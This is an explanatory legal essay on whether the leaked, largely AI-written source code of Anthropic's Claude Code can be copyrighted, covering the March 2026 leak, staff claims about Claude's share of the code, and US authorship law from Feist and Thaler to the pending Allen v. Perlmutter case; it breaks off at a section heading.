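# Whether Claude Code's largely AI-written source code can be copyrighted

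## The leak and the copyright rules that bear on it

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the program directs a Claude model as it reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. Anthropic opened a limited preview in February 2025 and released the tool publicly that May, according to *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026). On 31 March 2026, outsiders found that Anthropic had mistakenly published the tool's source code, the human-readable text of the program. The company sent copyright notices to have copies removed. But American copyright law protects only expression that a human originated, and Anthropic's own staff had said that Claude writes nearly all of the company's code. The leak therefore made it a practical question whether anyone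 holds the copyright in a program that an AI largely wrote.

### What leaked on 31 March 2026

Version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package included its source map, a file that should have stayed on the programmers' own machines. Developers install Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software from which anyone can download. Before publishing there, sellers of closed software normally run their source code through a bundler, which merges the files into compact text that a computer can run but a person can hardly read. A source map links that text back to the original code so that programmers can trace a fault to the line that caused it.

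The map was 59.8 megabytes, according to *The Claude Source Code Leak* (2026) in the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, and anyone could use it to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of TypeScript (a variant of JavaScript) in 1,906 files. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, announced the find on the social network X early that morning. Within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), people had archived the complete code in several places on GitHub, where most programmers store and share their work, and tens of thousands of others were copying it from there.

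Anthropic called the event "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The security company Trend Micro explained more specifically that the build tool, Bun, produces source maps by default, and that the project's list of files to leave out of the package did not mention them. An outside researcher, Roy Paz, suspected that someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this to the magazine Fortune, whose article *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) also says that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in much the same way in February 2025. In all of these accounts, Anthropic released the code itself and nobody broke in, which matters a good deal for trade secrets and much less for copyright.

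The leak exposed what engineers call the harness, the software around the AI model, but not the model itself. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces, and those stayed with Anthropic, as did customer data and credentials. In *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission*, the lawyers Gregg and Koustenis (2026) compare the harness, which assigns tasks, manages file edits and delivers the model's answers, to a control panel between the user and the model. The copyright dispute therefore concerns fairly ordinary application code, which falls under the rules that courts have long applied to word processors and operating systems.

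The first question is how much of the leaked code, if any, Anthropic has a copyright in. The second is whether a person infringes that copyright by having an AI rewrite the code, as the developer of a Python version named claw-code did within hours of the leak. If no copyright covers a passage, anyone may copy it word for word or rewrite it without infringing. Even if a copyright does cover the passage, a rewrite may still be lawful, because copyright in a program leaves a large part of the program free for everyone to use.

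### What copyright protects in a program

Section 102(a) of the Copyright Act of 1976, in *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, protects "original works of authorship" once they are fixed in a tangible medium, meaning that a copy exists which is stable enough for people or machines to read later. A programmer who writes a new routine and saves the file has a copyright in it from that moment, without an application, a fee or a © sign. Under section 408(a), in *Chapter 4*, protection does not depend on registration with the U.S. Copyright Office. But the owner of an American work must apply for registration, and receive either a certificate or a refusal, before suing for infringement. An owner who registers late may also lose the right to statutory damages (sums that a court can award without proof of actual loss) and attorney's fees.

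When a work is written over time, section 101 of the Copyright Act treats the portion fixed at any given time as the work as of that time. If the work has several versions, each is a separate work. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code is therefore a different work from the February 2025 preview, even where the two share text. A finding about who wrote one would not automatically apply to the other.

Most of the later argument depends on originality, and the leading case on it is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). The case set a small Kansas telephone company, which had compiled a directory of its subscribers, against a publisher of larger regional directories. Writing for the Court, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor defined an original work as one that the author created independently, rather than copied, and that has "at least some minimal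 degree of creativity". She called the required level extremely low. The Court still held that the white pages fell short of it. The company's effort had made the directory useful but not original, because the company had only listed the name, town and telephone number of everyone who applied for service.

For software, this means that a file listing every country's dialling code in alphabetical order has no copyright, however long someone spent checking it. A routine will usually qualify if its author chose how to divide up the task, name the parts and explain them in comments. The work does not have to be new, so two programmers who write nearly the same routine without seeing each other's code can each hold a copyright in their own. The size of the code base, 512,000 lines, is evidence of labour by people or machines, but is not by itself evidence of originality.

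*Feist* refers to creation "by the author", but the definitions in section 101 of the Copyright Act do not include "author". Congress also deliberately left "original works of authorship" undefined. The House committee that drafted the Act explained in its report that Congress wanted to keep the standard courts had already developed. The human authorship requirement therefore rests on how judges and the Copyright Office have read the statute as a whole.

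Copyright law classes programs as literary works, a category that covers anything expressed in words, numbers or other symbols, regardless of literary merit. *Chapter 2*, from the casebook publisher CALI, notes that lawyers generally apply the label even to a program in machine-readable form, which is only a string of zeros and ones. Both the readable TypeScript and the compact bundle that Anthropic meant to publish are therefore eligible for copyright. However, the House committee included programs only to the extent that they contain authorship in the programmer's expression of ideas, "as distinguished from the ideas themselves".

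Under Section 102(b), copyright never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", in whatever form the work describes or embodies it. The committee had programs in mind, because some people had worried that a copyright in a program would give its owner control over the method the program uses. Its report, reproduced in the U.S. Code, says that the programmer's expression is copyrightable but the actual processes and methods are not.

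For example, according to the newsletter article *Inside Claude Code*, engineers who studied the leak found that Claude Code's memory always keeps in view a short index of pointers to longer notes, which the program opens when it needs them. This saves space in the model's limited working memory. Copyright does not protect methods, so it does not stop a competitor from building a coding agent that works this way, even if the competitor learned of the idea from the leak. Trade secret law is a separate matter. Copyright does bar the competitor from copying the particular lines of Anthropic's code that carry out the method, assuming that those lines have a human author.

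The principle is hard to apply to software because nearly everything in a program is there to make it do something. A programmer who needs the larger of two numbers has very few ways to write the code, so a copyright in one of them would come close to a copyright in the operation itself. The protectable expression is what remains after a court sets aside the ideas, the functions, the standard elements and any material without an author, and it can be much less than the program's full text. That would be true of Claude Code even if people had typed every line, and the doubt about AI authorship could reduce the protectable part further.

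### What the copyright owner can forbid

Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives a copyright owner several exclusive rights. Three matter for the leaked code: the rights to reproduce the work in copies, to prepare derivative works based on it, and to distribute copies to the public. Anyone who violates one of these rights is an infringer, unless an exception such as fair use applies. A developer who downloaded the leaked files and posted them on GitHub both reproduced and distributed them, which is a clear case of infringement to the extent that Anthropic has a copyright in them.

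The developer got the files from Anthropic's own package, but that doesn't change who owns any copyright in them. Under Section 202, owning a copyright is separate from owning an object that contains the work. A person can therefore have a copy of the file without having any rights in the program, just as someone who buys a novel may not print more copies.

Copying also need not be exact to infringe. The House committee wrote that a person infringes by reproducing a work "in whole or in any substantial part", and by imitation as well as by duplication. In the committee's view, a copy that departs widely from the original still infringes if it takes the author's expression and not merely the ideas. Someone who takes another programmer's file, renames all the variables and reorders a few functions has probably still copied the expression.

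A derivative work is one based on an earlier work. The statute lists translations, abridgments and film versions as examples, and also covers any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed or adapted. The closest equivalent in software is a port, such as a TypeScript program rewritten file by file in Python. An article explaining how the TypeScript program works is different. The committee explained that a new work must incorporate some portion of the copyrighted work in some form to infringe, and that a detailed commentary normally does not. An AI rewrite could infringe or not, depending on how much of the original's expression it keeps.

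Section 103 contains two further rules about derivative works. First, the copyright in a derivative work covers only what the later author added and does not affect the status of the older material. Suppose a programmer writes the first version of a tool by hand and an AI then doubles its length. The programmer's copyright in the original code continues in the longer version, and whether the new half is protected is a separate question. Second, where a work uses copyrighted material unlawfully, the parts that use it get no protection. The committee's example was an unauthorized translation of a novel, in which the translator would get no copyright at all. A programmer who ports someone else's program without permission or a defence likewise gets no copyright in the port.

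### Authors, owners and takedown notices

Many discussions of AI-written code confuse the author of a work with the owner of its copyright. Copyright belongs initially to the author, under section 201(a) in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*. The author can then transfer it, in whole or in part, by a signed document. If a freelance programmer writes a plug-in and later sells the copyright to a company, the programmer remains the author but the company becomes the owner. After the sale, the company can sue over new infringements but the programmer cannot.

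When an employee writes code as part of the job, the code is a work made for hire, and the law treats the employer as its author from the start. Anthropic is therefore the legal author of code that its engineers wrote themselves, and it needs no transfer from them. But the work-made-for-hire rule presupposes that an employee prepared the work, and a transfer can only pass on a copyright that already exists, so neither creates a copyright in text that had no author.

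Anthropic has so far relied on takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). A takedown notice is a written request for a company that hosts other people's material, such as GitHub, to remove something that infringes copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *DMCA Designated Agent Directory*, the sender must identify the copyrighted work and the material to be removed, declare a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized, and affirm under penalty of perjury that they may act for the owner of the right. The host must then act quickly to keep its protection from liability for what its users post. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which must also be made under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, according to the Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*.

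No judge reviews a takedown notice before the material is removed, and the sender does not have to prove that a human wrote the material. The owner of a small app who finds its source code on GitHub can normally get it removed by properly completing a form. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project folders) in response to Anthropic's first notices, although no court had considered whether the code had a human author.

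## How much of Claude Code was written by Claude

The leaked files do not show who wrote which line, because the source map restores only the text of one release, not the record of how it was written. Outsiders have to rely on statements from Anthropic and its staff, which cover different periods and count different things. Together, these statements make it very likely that Claude wrote most of the leaked code, but they do not show that it wrote all of it.

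### What Anthropic and its staff said

The most quoted statement comes from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. In late January 2026, he wrote in a reply on X to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that "pretty much 100% of our code" came from Claude Code running the model Opus 4.5. He also wrote that the share for his own code had been 100% for "two+ months", without even small edits by hand. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its "100% vibe coded" computer programs* reproduces the post.

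"Our code" could mean the team's code or the whole company's. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) interprets it as the company's and reports lower figures from an Anthropic spokesperson, who gave 70% to 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code. Legal commentary has since repeated the 90% figure, for example in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). That figure is the most useful of the early ones because it concerns the leaked product and dates from two months before the leak.

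Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs group, spoke at the Cisco AI Summit on 3 February 2026. TechStory attributes the often-repeated line "Claude is being written by Claude" to that appearance. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* gives a fuller and more guarded quotation, in which he said that for "most products" at Anthropic it was "effectively 100% just Claude writing". Krieger did not say which products were the exceptions.

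Four weeks before the leak, Cherny gave a lower figure for the whole company. He said on The Pragmatic Engineer (2026) podcast, released on 4 March, that Claude Code wrote something like 80% of the code at Anthropic on average. This is consistent with the January post if "our code" meant the team's code, but if it meant the company's, one of the two figures was imprecise.

The claims became stronger after the leak. beSpacific's *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026), posted on 6 May, repeats a remark by Cherny that there was "no more manually written code anywhere at the company". Lichtenberg's *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (2026) reports that Cherny said at a conference in June, "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code".

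The company's own measurements from the same months are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared code base) in May 2026. The latest figure, for September, is more than 90% of code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which cites the November update to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Both numbers describe code added after version 2.1.88 leaked, so they are only indirect evidence about that version.

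### What the percentages count

Most of these figures measure new code, not the whole code base. If Claude writes every line that a team adds this month, the team can truthfully say that Claude writes 100% of its code, even if people typed half of the existing program years ago. Cherny's statements are mostly about new code, while the spokesperson's 90% could refer to either. WorkOS, in notes on an interview with Cherny, reports that the team writes over 90% of its code "with Claude Code". This is vaguer still, because it could include functions that an engineer half typed and the tool finished.

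Claude's share also depends on the unit being counted. In the *Mike Krieger* episode of Lenny's Podcast, Krieger estimated that Claude Code generated probably over 70% of pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to the shared code. Pull requests vary in length, so this figure gives little indication of the share of lines Claude wrote. If Claude submits nine one-line fixes and an engineer submits one new feature of 1,000 lines, Claude has produced 90% of the pull requests but less than 1% of the lines.

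Anthropic explains in a footnote that its figure of more than 80% is the share of lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code, so the two figures are compatible. Anthropic also notes that its attribution system has gaps and that the unattributed lines include automatically generated code, so people did not write all of the remaining lines.

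None of the percentages measures who designed the program. An engineer may have decided how to divide a feature into modules and what each should do, and Claude may then have typed every line. Anthropic published a somewhat closer measure in September 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. That figure covers much more than Claude Code, but it suggests that the share of work Claude directs is far smaller than the share of code it types.

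### How much hand-written code could have survived

Claude Code predates the period when Claude wrote nearly all the code. Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024, and the product grew out of a small tool that reported what song Cherny was listening to, according to Platformer. Before the February 2025 preview, Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic was in the low single digits. WorkOS estimates that the early tool wrote perhaps 10% to 20% of Cherny's own code. People must therefore have written most of the first versions.

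Cherny stopped writing code by hand in October or November 2025. The January post implies late November at the latest, while the June remark, "I think, eight months", suggests October. The leak came at the end of March 2026, so Claude had been writing all of his code for at most about six months of Claude Code's history of roughly a year and a half. Other engineers on the team may have stopped later, or not entirely.

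However, the team rewrites the program constantly. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on 27 December, Cherny reported adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000 in thirty days, all through Claude. This one engineer's removals equal about 7% of the size of the leaked code, though some of the removed lines may have been only days old or part of other projects. Product Tapas quotes Cherny as saying on a podcast that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier, and that 80% of the code base was less than a couple of months old.

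If that was also true on 31 March 2026, all the code from before the end of September 2025, including the hand-written prototype, was gone. But the remark was spoken, and "part" may have meant a feature or component rather than a line of code.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Claude Code had 300,000 lines when people stopped writing its code by hand, and people had written 20% of them, or 60,000. Suppose the team then replaced a third of the old code, evenly across human and AI lines, so that 40,000 human-written lines survived. Those lines would make up 7.8% of a leaked program of 512,000 lines.

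If the team replaced 80% of the old code instead of a third, and the other assumptions stay the same, 12,000 human-written lines survive, or 2.3% of the leaked program. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the team replaced code evenly. Replacing a third of the old code means replacing 100,000 lines. If Claude wrote all of those, the 60,000 human-written lines survive and make up 11.7% of the leaked program. If the team started with the oldest code, which people had mostly written, all of the human-written lines could be gone.

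The real number could lie outside this range, because nobody outside Anthropic knows the starting values. A count of surviving lines may also understate the human contribution. When a model moves a human-written function to another file and renames its variables, the version history records new lines, but much of the programmer's expression may remain.

### What the engineers still did

Anthropic describes the engineer's role as "directing and reviewing". When asked in February 2026 why the company still hired developers, Cherny said, in a remark Willison also recorded, that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. Of these tasks, only prompting contributes directly to the code, and the Copyright Office does not currently treat prompts alone as authorship.

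Prompts can vary widely in how much they determine. An engineer might write a two-page specification naming each module and describing how they exchange data, or might paste in an error message and ask for a fix. Anthropic's account suggests that the second kind had become common by the spring of 2026. Anthropic says that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one example, an engineer gave Claude access to a failing system and little more than some text, and Claude found the cause in about two hours.

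People also corrected the model as it worked. Anthropic says that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had been falling for a year, which means that they still did it. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections. Six months earlier the rate had been 50 percentage points lower, or about 26%. So while the team was writing much of the code that later leaked, most such sessions either needed a person to step in or did not clearly succeed. (Another Claude model judged success, and the figures cover the whole company.)

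Some engineers may have edited the output directly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January that some engineers had stopped writing code and now let models generate it while they focused on editing. But Cherny made no edits by hand. A court assessing how much of the program's wording came from humans would want to know which practice was typical of the team.

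The evidence on review gives less support to a claim of close human control. Lichtenberg reports that several instances of Claude review each pull request before a person gives final approval. Cherny said that on many mornings, finished pull requests were waiting that Claude had come up with itself and tested from end to end, with screenshots. Cherny added that in most Claude Code sessions, another Claude does the prompting. These remarks date from June, and the practice may have been less advanced in March.

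It is also uncertain how carefully people read what they approve. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Engineers, whose agents presumably produce more, are unlikely to have read every line.

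The statements contain the least information about how engineers chose between versions. A team that discards and rewrites its program this often must repeatedly decide which version to keep, and an engineer who asks for three designs of a screen and picks one has made a choice that shapes the product. But published figures don't show how often engineers made such choices, or whether they compared the code itself or only how the program ran.

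### What evidence a court could use

Anyone Anthropic sued would start with Cherny's and Krieger's public statements. American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use what the other side's employees said about matters within their jobs. The statements would not bind Anthropic, which could explain or contradict them.

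The statements are good evidence that Claude typed most of the new code, because Cherny ran the product and said much the same thing for months, and the company's measurements support them. But they do not identify who wrote any particular file, and even at the spokesperson's 90%, humans could have written tens of thousands of lines. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a wshoffner.dev post by a software blogger who is not a lawyer, therefore goes too far in arguing that the statements "directly undermine any claim of human authorship" over the leaked code. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright disputes, is more careful and calls it unclear whether the remarks cover all 512,000 lines.

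Anthropic could reply that its staff exaggerated to promote the product. Nolan notes that people in the industry have reasons to talk up their own tools. The prospectus makes this reply harder to defend, because a company can be liable to investors for a materially false statement in one. Still, the prospectus's figure is for September 2026 and does not prove what engineers did in 2025.

The version history would be much better evidence. The version-control system that programmers use for shared code records the date and account for every commit, and can show which commit last changed each line. In a lawsuit, the defendant could demand this history in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records. An expert could then sort the lines of version 2.1.88 by age and replace the invented numbers above with real ones.

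But a line's age doesn't establish who wrote it. A commit may be recorded under an engineer's name even if Claude wrote all of it, and automatic reformatting can make an old line look new. Anthropic's attribution system would help, since the company must have some record of which lines came from Claude to calculate its percentages. Anthropic says that record has gaps, and both sides would argue over the lines it doesn't cover.

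If Anthropic kept session logs, an expert could use them to determine what the engineer asked for, what Claude produced, and what the engineer rejected or changed before the commit, which the version history cannot show. The engineer might have pasted in forty lines of their own code and asked Claude to extend them, or made a one-sentence request and committed 2,000 lines that nobody altered. Where one Claude instance prompted another, the expert would have to trace the prompts back to find any human instruction.

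Engineers could also testify about why a part of the program is structured as it is. Their testimony would carry the most weight where a design document or detailed specification from the time supports it. Without such records, memory is weak evidence about code produced this quickly. Cherny reported submitting 22 pull requests on one day in January and 27 the day before, and he is unlikely to remember who shaped a particular function in any of them.

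## What United States law requires of a human author

Judges and the Copyright Office derived the human authorship requirement from the Constitution, the wording of the Copyright Act, and disputes over a photograph, a garden, a book attributed to celestial beings, and pictures taken by a monkey. The courts that have considered the question agree that a machine cannot be an author. They have said much less about how much a person must contribute when a machine produces the text or image, and most of the detailed guidance comes from the Copyright Office.

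### From the Constitution to a monkey's photographs

The Constitution lets Congress give "Authors" an exclusive right to their "Writings" for limited times. The clause does not itself give anyone a copyright. Because it lets Congress grant copyrights only to authors, the meaning of "author" limits what Congress can do under it.

The Supreme Court considered that limit in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). As Bomboy recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026), the case concerned a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company that had copied it argued that a photograph has no author because a camera only records what is in front of it. The Court disagreed, defining an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". It found that the portrait owed its origin to the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, who had posed Wilde, arranged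 the costume and draperies, set the light and shade and drawn out the expression.

The Court did not extend copyright to every photograph. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, read *Sarony* as protecting a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and lighting. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a dispute over an AI image, relies on both cases. People who want copyright in AI output also cite *Sarony*, because it shows that a person can be the author of an image that a machine physically made. The two sides disagree about how much of the image the person must decide.

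In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the best-known case about a non-human creator, an animal rights group sued a photographer on behalf of a macaque that had taken pictures of itself with his camera. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an animal cannot sue under the Copyright Act because the Act's references to spouses and heirs "imply humanity". It did not decide whether the photographer was the author.

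Other appeals courts had already addressed authorship more directly. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit denied copyright in a wildflower garden because its form came from natural forces and authors must be human. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), both sides believed that celestial beings had dictated a book. The Ninth Circuit required "some element of human creativity" and found it in the way people had selected and arranged the revelations. The Copyright Office now protects some works containing AI output on similar grounds.

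### What the D.C. Circuit decided in Thaler

The leading case on AI is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine and applied to register a picture it had made. The application named the machine as the author and Thaler as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused, a district court upheld the refusal, and the appeals court affirmed on 18 March 2025.

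The court held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Judge Patricia Millett inferred this from what the Act assumes about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some of the author's rights pass to a widow, widower or children. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act treats the machines it mentions as tools that people own and repair.

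Millett argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense for humans and not for machines. She did not claim that an author needs every attribute they refer to. An author may be childless, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrightable books when the law barred them from owning the copyrights.

The court also relied on history. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about computer-made works was whether a human was basically the author, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". The Office formally adopted the human authorship requirement in 1973, and the court inferred that Congress kept this settled meaning when it passed the Act three years later. In 1978 a commission created by Congress concluded that a computer, like a camera or typewriter, does only what someone directs it to do. That description fits the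 computers of the 1970s better than a model that supplies details its user did not specify. The commission's view helps explain why Congress did not regard machines as authors, but it is of little use in deciding when a person using a model counts as an author.

Thaler also argued that the law already accepts non-human authors, because companies can be authors under the work-made-for-hire rule, and that the Creativity Machine was in effect an employee whose work belonged to its employer. The court answered that an employer is only "considered the author", because the rule passes the human creator's status to the employer, and this picture had no human creator. A company therefore cannot make up for the lack of a human author by calling an AI model its employee.

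### What Thaler left open

Thaler told the Copyright Office more than once that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He first argued in the district court that a person who builds and uses such a machine is the author of what it makes. The district court ruled that he had raised this argument too late, and the D.C. Circuit declined to consider it. *Thaler* therefore does not decide whether someone who prompts an AI model is the author of the output. The D.C. Circuit also expressly set aside disagreements about how much AI a human author may use.

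The court also declined to decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not use its copyright power to protect works created entirely by a machine. Otherwise, the requirement comes only from the statute, which Congress can amend.

The court did not hold that people who use AI are authors of its output, although one passage, read alone, suggests that a user can be the author of whatever the model produces. Rejecting Thaler's complaint that the rule leaves AI works unprotected, the court wrote that it requires only a human author, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". The court was answering a policy argument there, and it went on to cite the Copyright Office's guidance, under which whether a user is an author depends on how they used the tool.

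A Wolters Kluwer commentary on *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the result but expects the human authorship requirement to have little practical effect. However, naming a human on the application form is not enough to satisfy the requirement. The Copyright Office has refused claims to AI-generated images even where the applicant was a person who claimed to have made them.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, four weeks before the Claude Code leak, and gave no reasons. The Solicitor General, who represents the government there, had urged it to refuse, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) explains that the refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place without a Supreme Court ruling on the issue. Such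 a refusal sets no precedent, and the D.C. Circuit's reading binds only the courts below it. Other courts may disagree, though none has yet recognised a machine as an author.

### How the Copyright Office treats prompts

The U.S. Copyright Office had addressed the question of users seven weeks before the *Thaler* decision, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the second part of a longer study. The report draws on more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which dealt with whether AI output can be copyrighted. It sets out the approach of the Office, which examines applications for registration. Courts may find the report persuasive, but they must interpret the Copyright Act for themselves.

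The Copyright Office distinguishes AI that assists a person's creativity from AI that replaces it. Assistance does not affect the author's copyright. A novelist who asks a model to criticise a chapter and then rewrites it alone has the same copyright as one who asked a friend. Copyright is harder to establish when the model produces the wording or the picture itself.

The Copyright Office considers prompts to be essentially instructions that convey ideas, which copyright does not cover. A prompt may be detailed, and may even contain expression of its own, but the model determines how it is carried out. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes a test in which Office staff asked for an image of a cat wearing glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The image showed such a cat, but the model determined its breed, colouring,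 pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand.

Earlier guidance from the Copyright Office gives an example closer to code. A person asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, and the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The person supplies only the subject and the style, which anyone may use.

The Copyright Office found support in cases about people who commission work from others. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote no code. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author. But in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man who had a printer combine several maps could be the author, because he directed the work in specific detail and the printer only carried it out.

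One weakness in the comparison with commissioned work is that the programmers in *S.O.S.* were human, so the court only had to decide which people were authors. If the person prompting an AI is not the author, the work has no author and the public may copy it freely. But the lack of another author doesn't make the person's instructions more expressive, and *Thaler* shows that courts will accept a work with no author.

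Repeated prompting does not change the Office's conclusion. The report compares revising and resubmitting a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, because the person gets more versions to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The time spent does not help either, since under *Feist* effort alone does not make a work copyrightable.

Some commenters replied that chance plays a part in protected works too, such as Jackson Pollock's drip paintings or a photograph that a wild animal wanders into. The Office accepted this, but said that Pollock was still mainly responsible for carrying out the idea. The issue is the degree of human control, and an artist can have plenty of control without predicting every detail.

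### Three routes to protection

The report lists three ways a person can obtain copyright in part of a work that contains AI output. One is to give the model their own expressive work, which must remain perceptible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had a model turn the drawing into a realistic image, *Rose Enigma*. The Office's registration covers what survived from the drawing, including the outline of the mask and the arrangement of stems and rosebuds. Kashtanova disclaimed what the model had added, such as the lighting and the three-dimensional look of the lips.

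A person can also modify the output creatively. The changes must meet the low standard of originality, and the copyright covers only those changes. The report mentions tools in the image generator Midjourney that let a user select part of a picture and have the model redo it. In a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), the Office says that these tools, "Unlike prompts alone", can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether particular changes are enough depends on the facts.

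The remaining route is to select or arrange AI material creatively. Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its images with Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of text and images, but not the individual images. Copyright in such an arrangement is thin. A rival who reproduced whole pages would infringe, but one who took a single picture and used it elsewhere might not. Similarly, a film can be copyrighted as a whole even if its AI-generated special effects are not copyrighted separately.

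The Copyright Office limited its conclusion on prompts to "current generally available technology". It said that systems might one day give users so much control that the machine's part became "rote or mechanical", and that it would keep monitoring technical and legal developments. Its January 2025 report relied largely on evidence from image generators that turned a short description into a finished picture. The report's general principle has held up better than its factual premise about how much control prompts give users, which someone using a newer system could contest.

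### Allen v. Perlmutter

A pending case in Colorado tests the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen applied to register the image that September without mentioning AI, but the Office already knew about its use from press coverage of the prize.

Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, or about 2,500 in all. He had it make variations of one he liked, picked a result, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with other software. He said his prompts had covered subject, tone, colour, composition and style, but he would not disclose their wording because he argued that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

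The examiner agreed that Allen's changes had added creative authorship and offered to consider registration if he limited his claim to them. Allen declined, and the Office refused to register the whole image. After two failed requests for reconsideration, he sued the Office.

In its brief of 16 January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen "likely could have successfully registered" the work by disclaiming the Midjourney image. A disclaimer can be short and need not list every tool or calculate how much of the picture each one produced. The Office also says it has granted thousands of registrations for works created using AI, up from the "hundreds" in its report a year earlier. These figures show that using AI does not disqualify a work, but not that the Office accepts prompting as authorship, since registrations that follow its rules exclude the AI-generated parts.

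The Office supports its account of Midjourney with the company's instructions to users. The company advised them to write short, simple prompts and warned that the system would randomize whatever they left out. It also noted that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In one example in the court record, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, eyes and shades of green.

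In a footnote, the Office says Allen's case does not concern models released from early 2025 onwards that let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. He could only accept a whole image or try again. A user has a better argument than Allen if the system keeps the earlier result and changes only what the user asks for next, as coding agents generally do.

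Judge William J. Martínez has the case (Law360, *Allen v. Perlmutter* docket page). On 25 August 2025, Allen asked for judgment without a trial (Artificial Inventor Project, *Allen v Perlmutter* timeline), and both sides completed their written arguments early in 2026, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the request as still pending on 7 July. No report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

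A ruling in Allen's case may have limited effect. The judge must interpret the Copyright Act independently but will defer to the Office's findings of fact if the record reasonably supports them. Because Allen withheld the prompts, the judge could uphold the refusal without deciding whether someone who wrote very detailed prompts could be an author. The Office argues that if Allen wins, the court should have it reconsider the application rather than order registration. Either way, one district judge's decision would not bind other courts.

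### The camera analogy and the choice of an output

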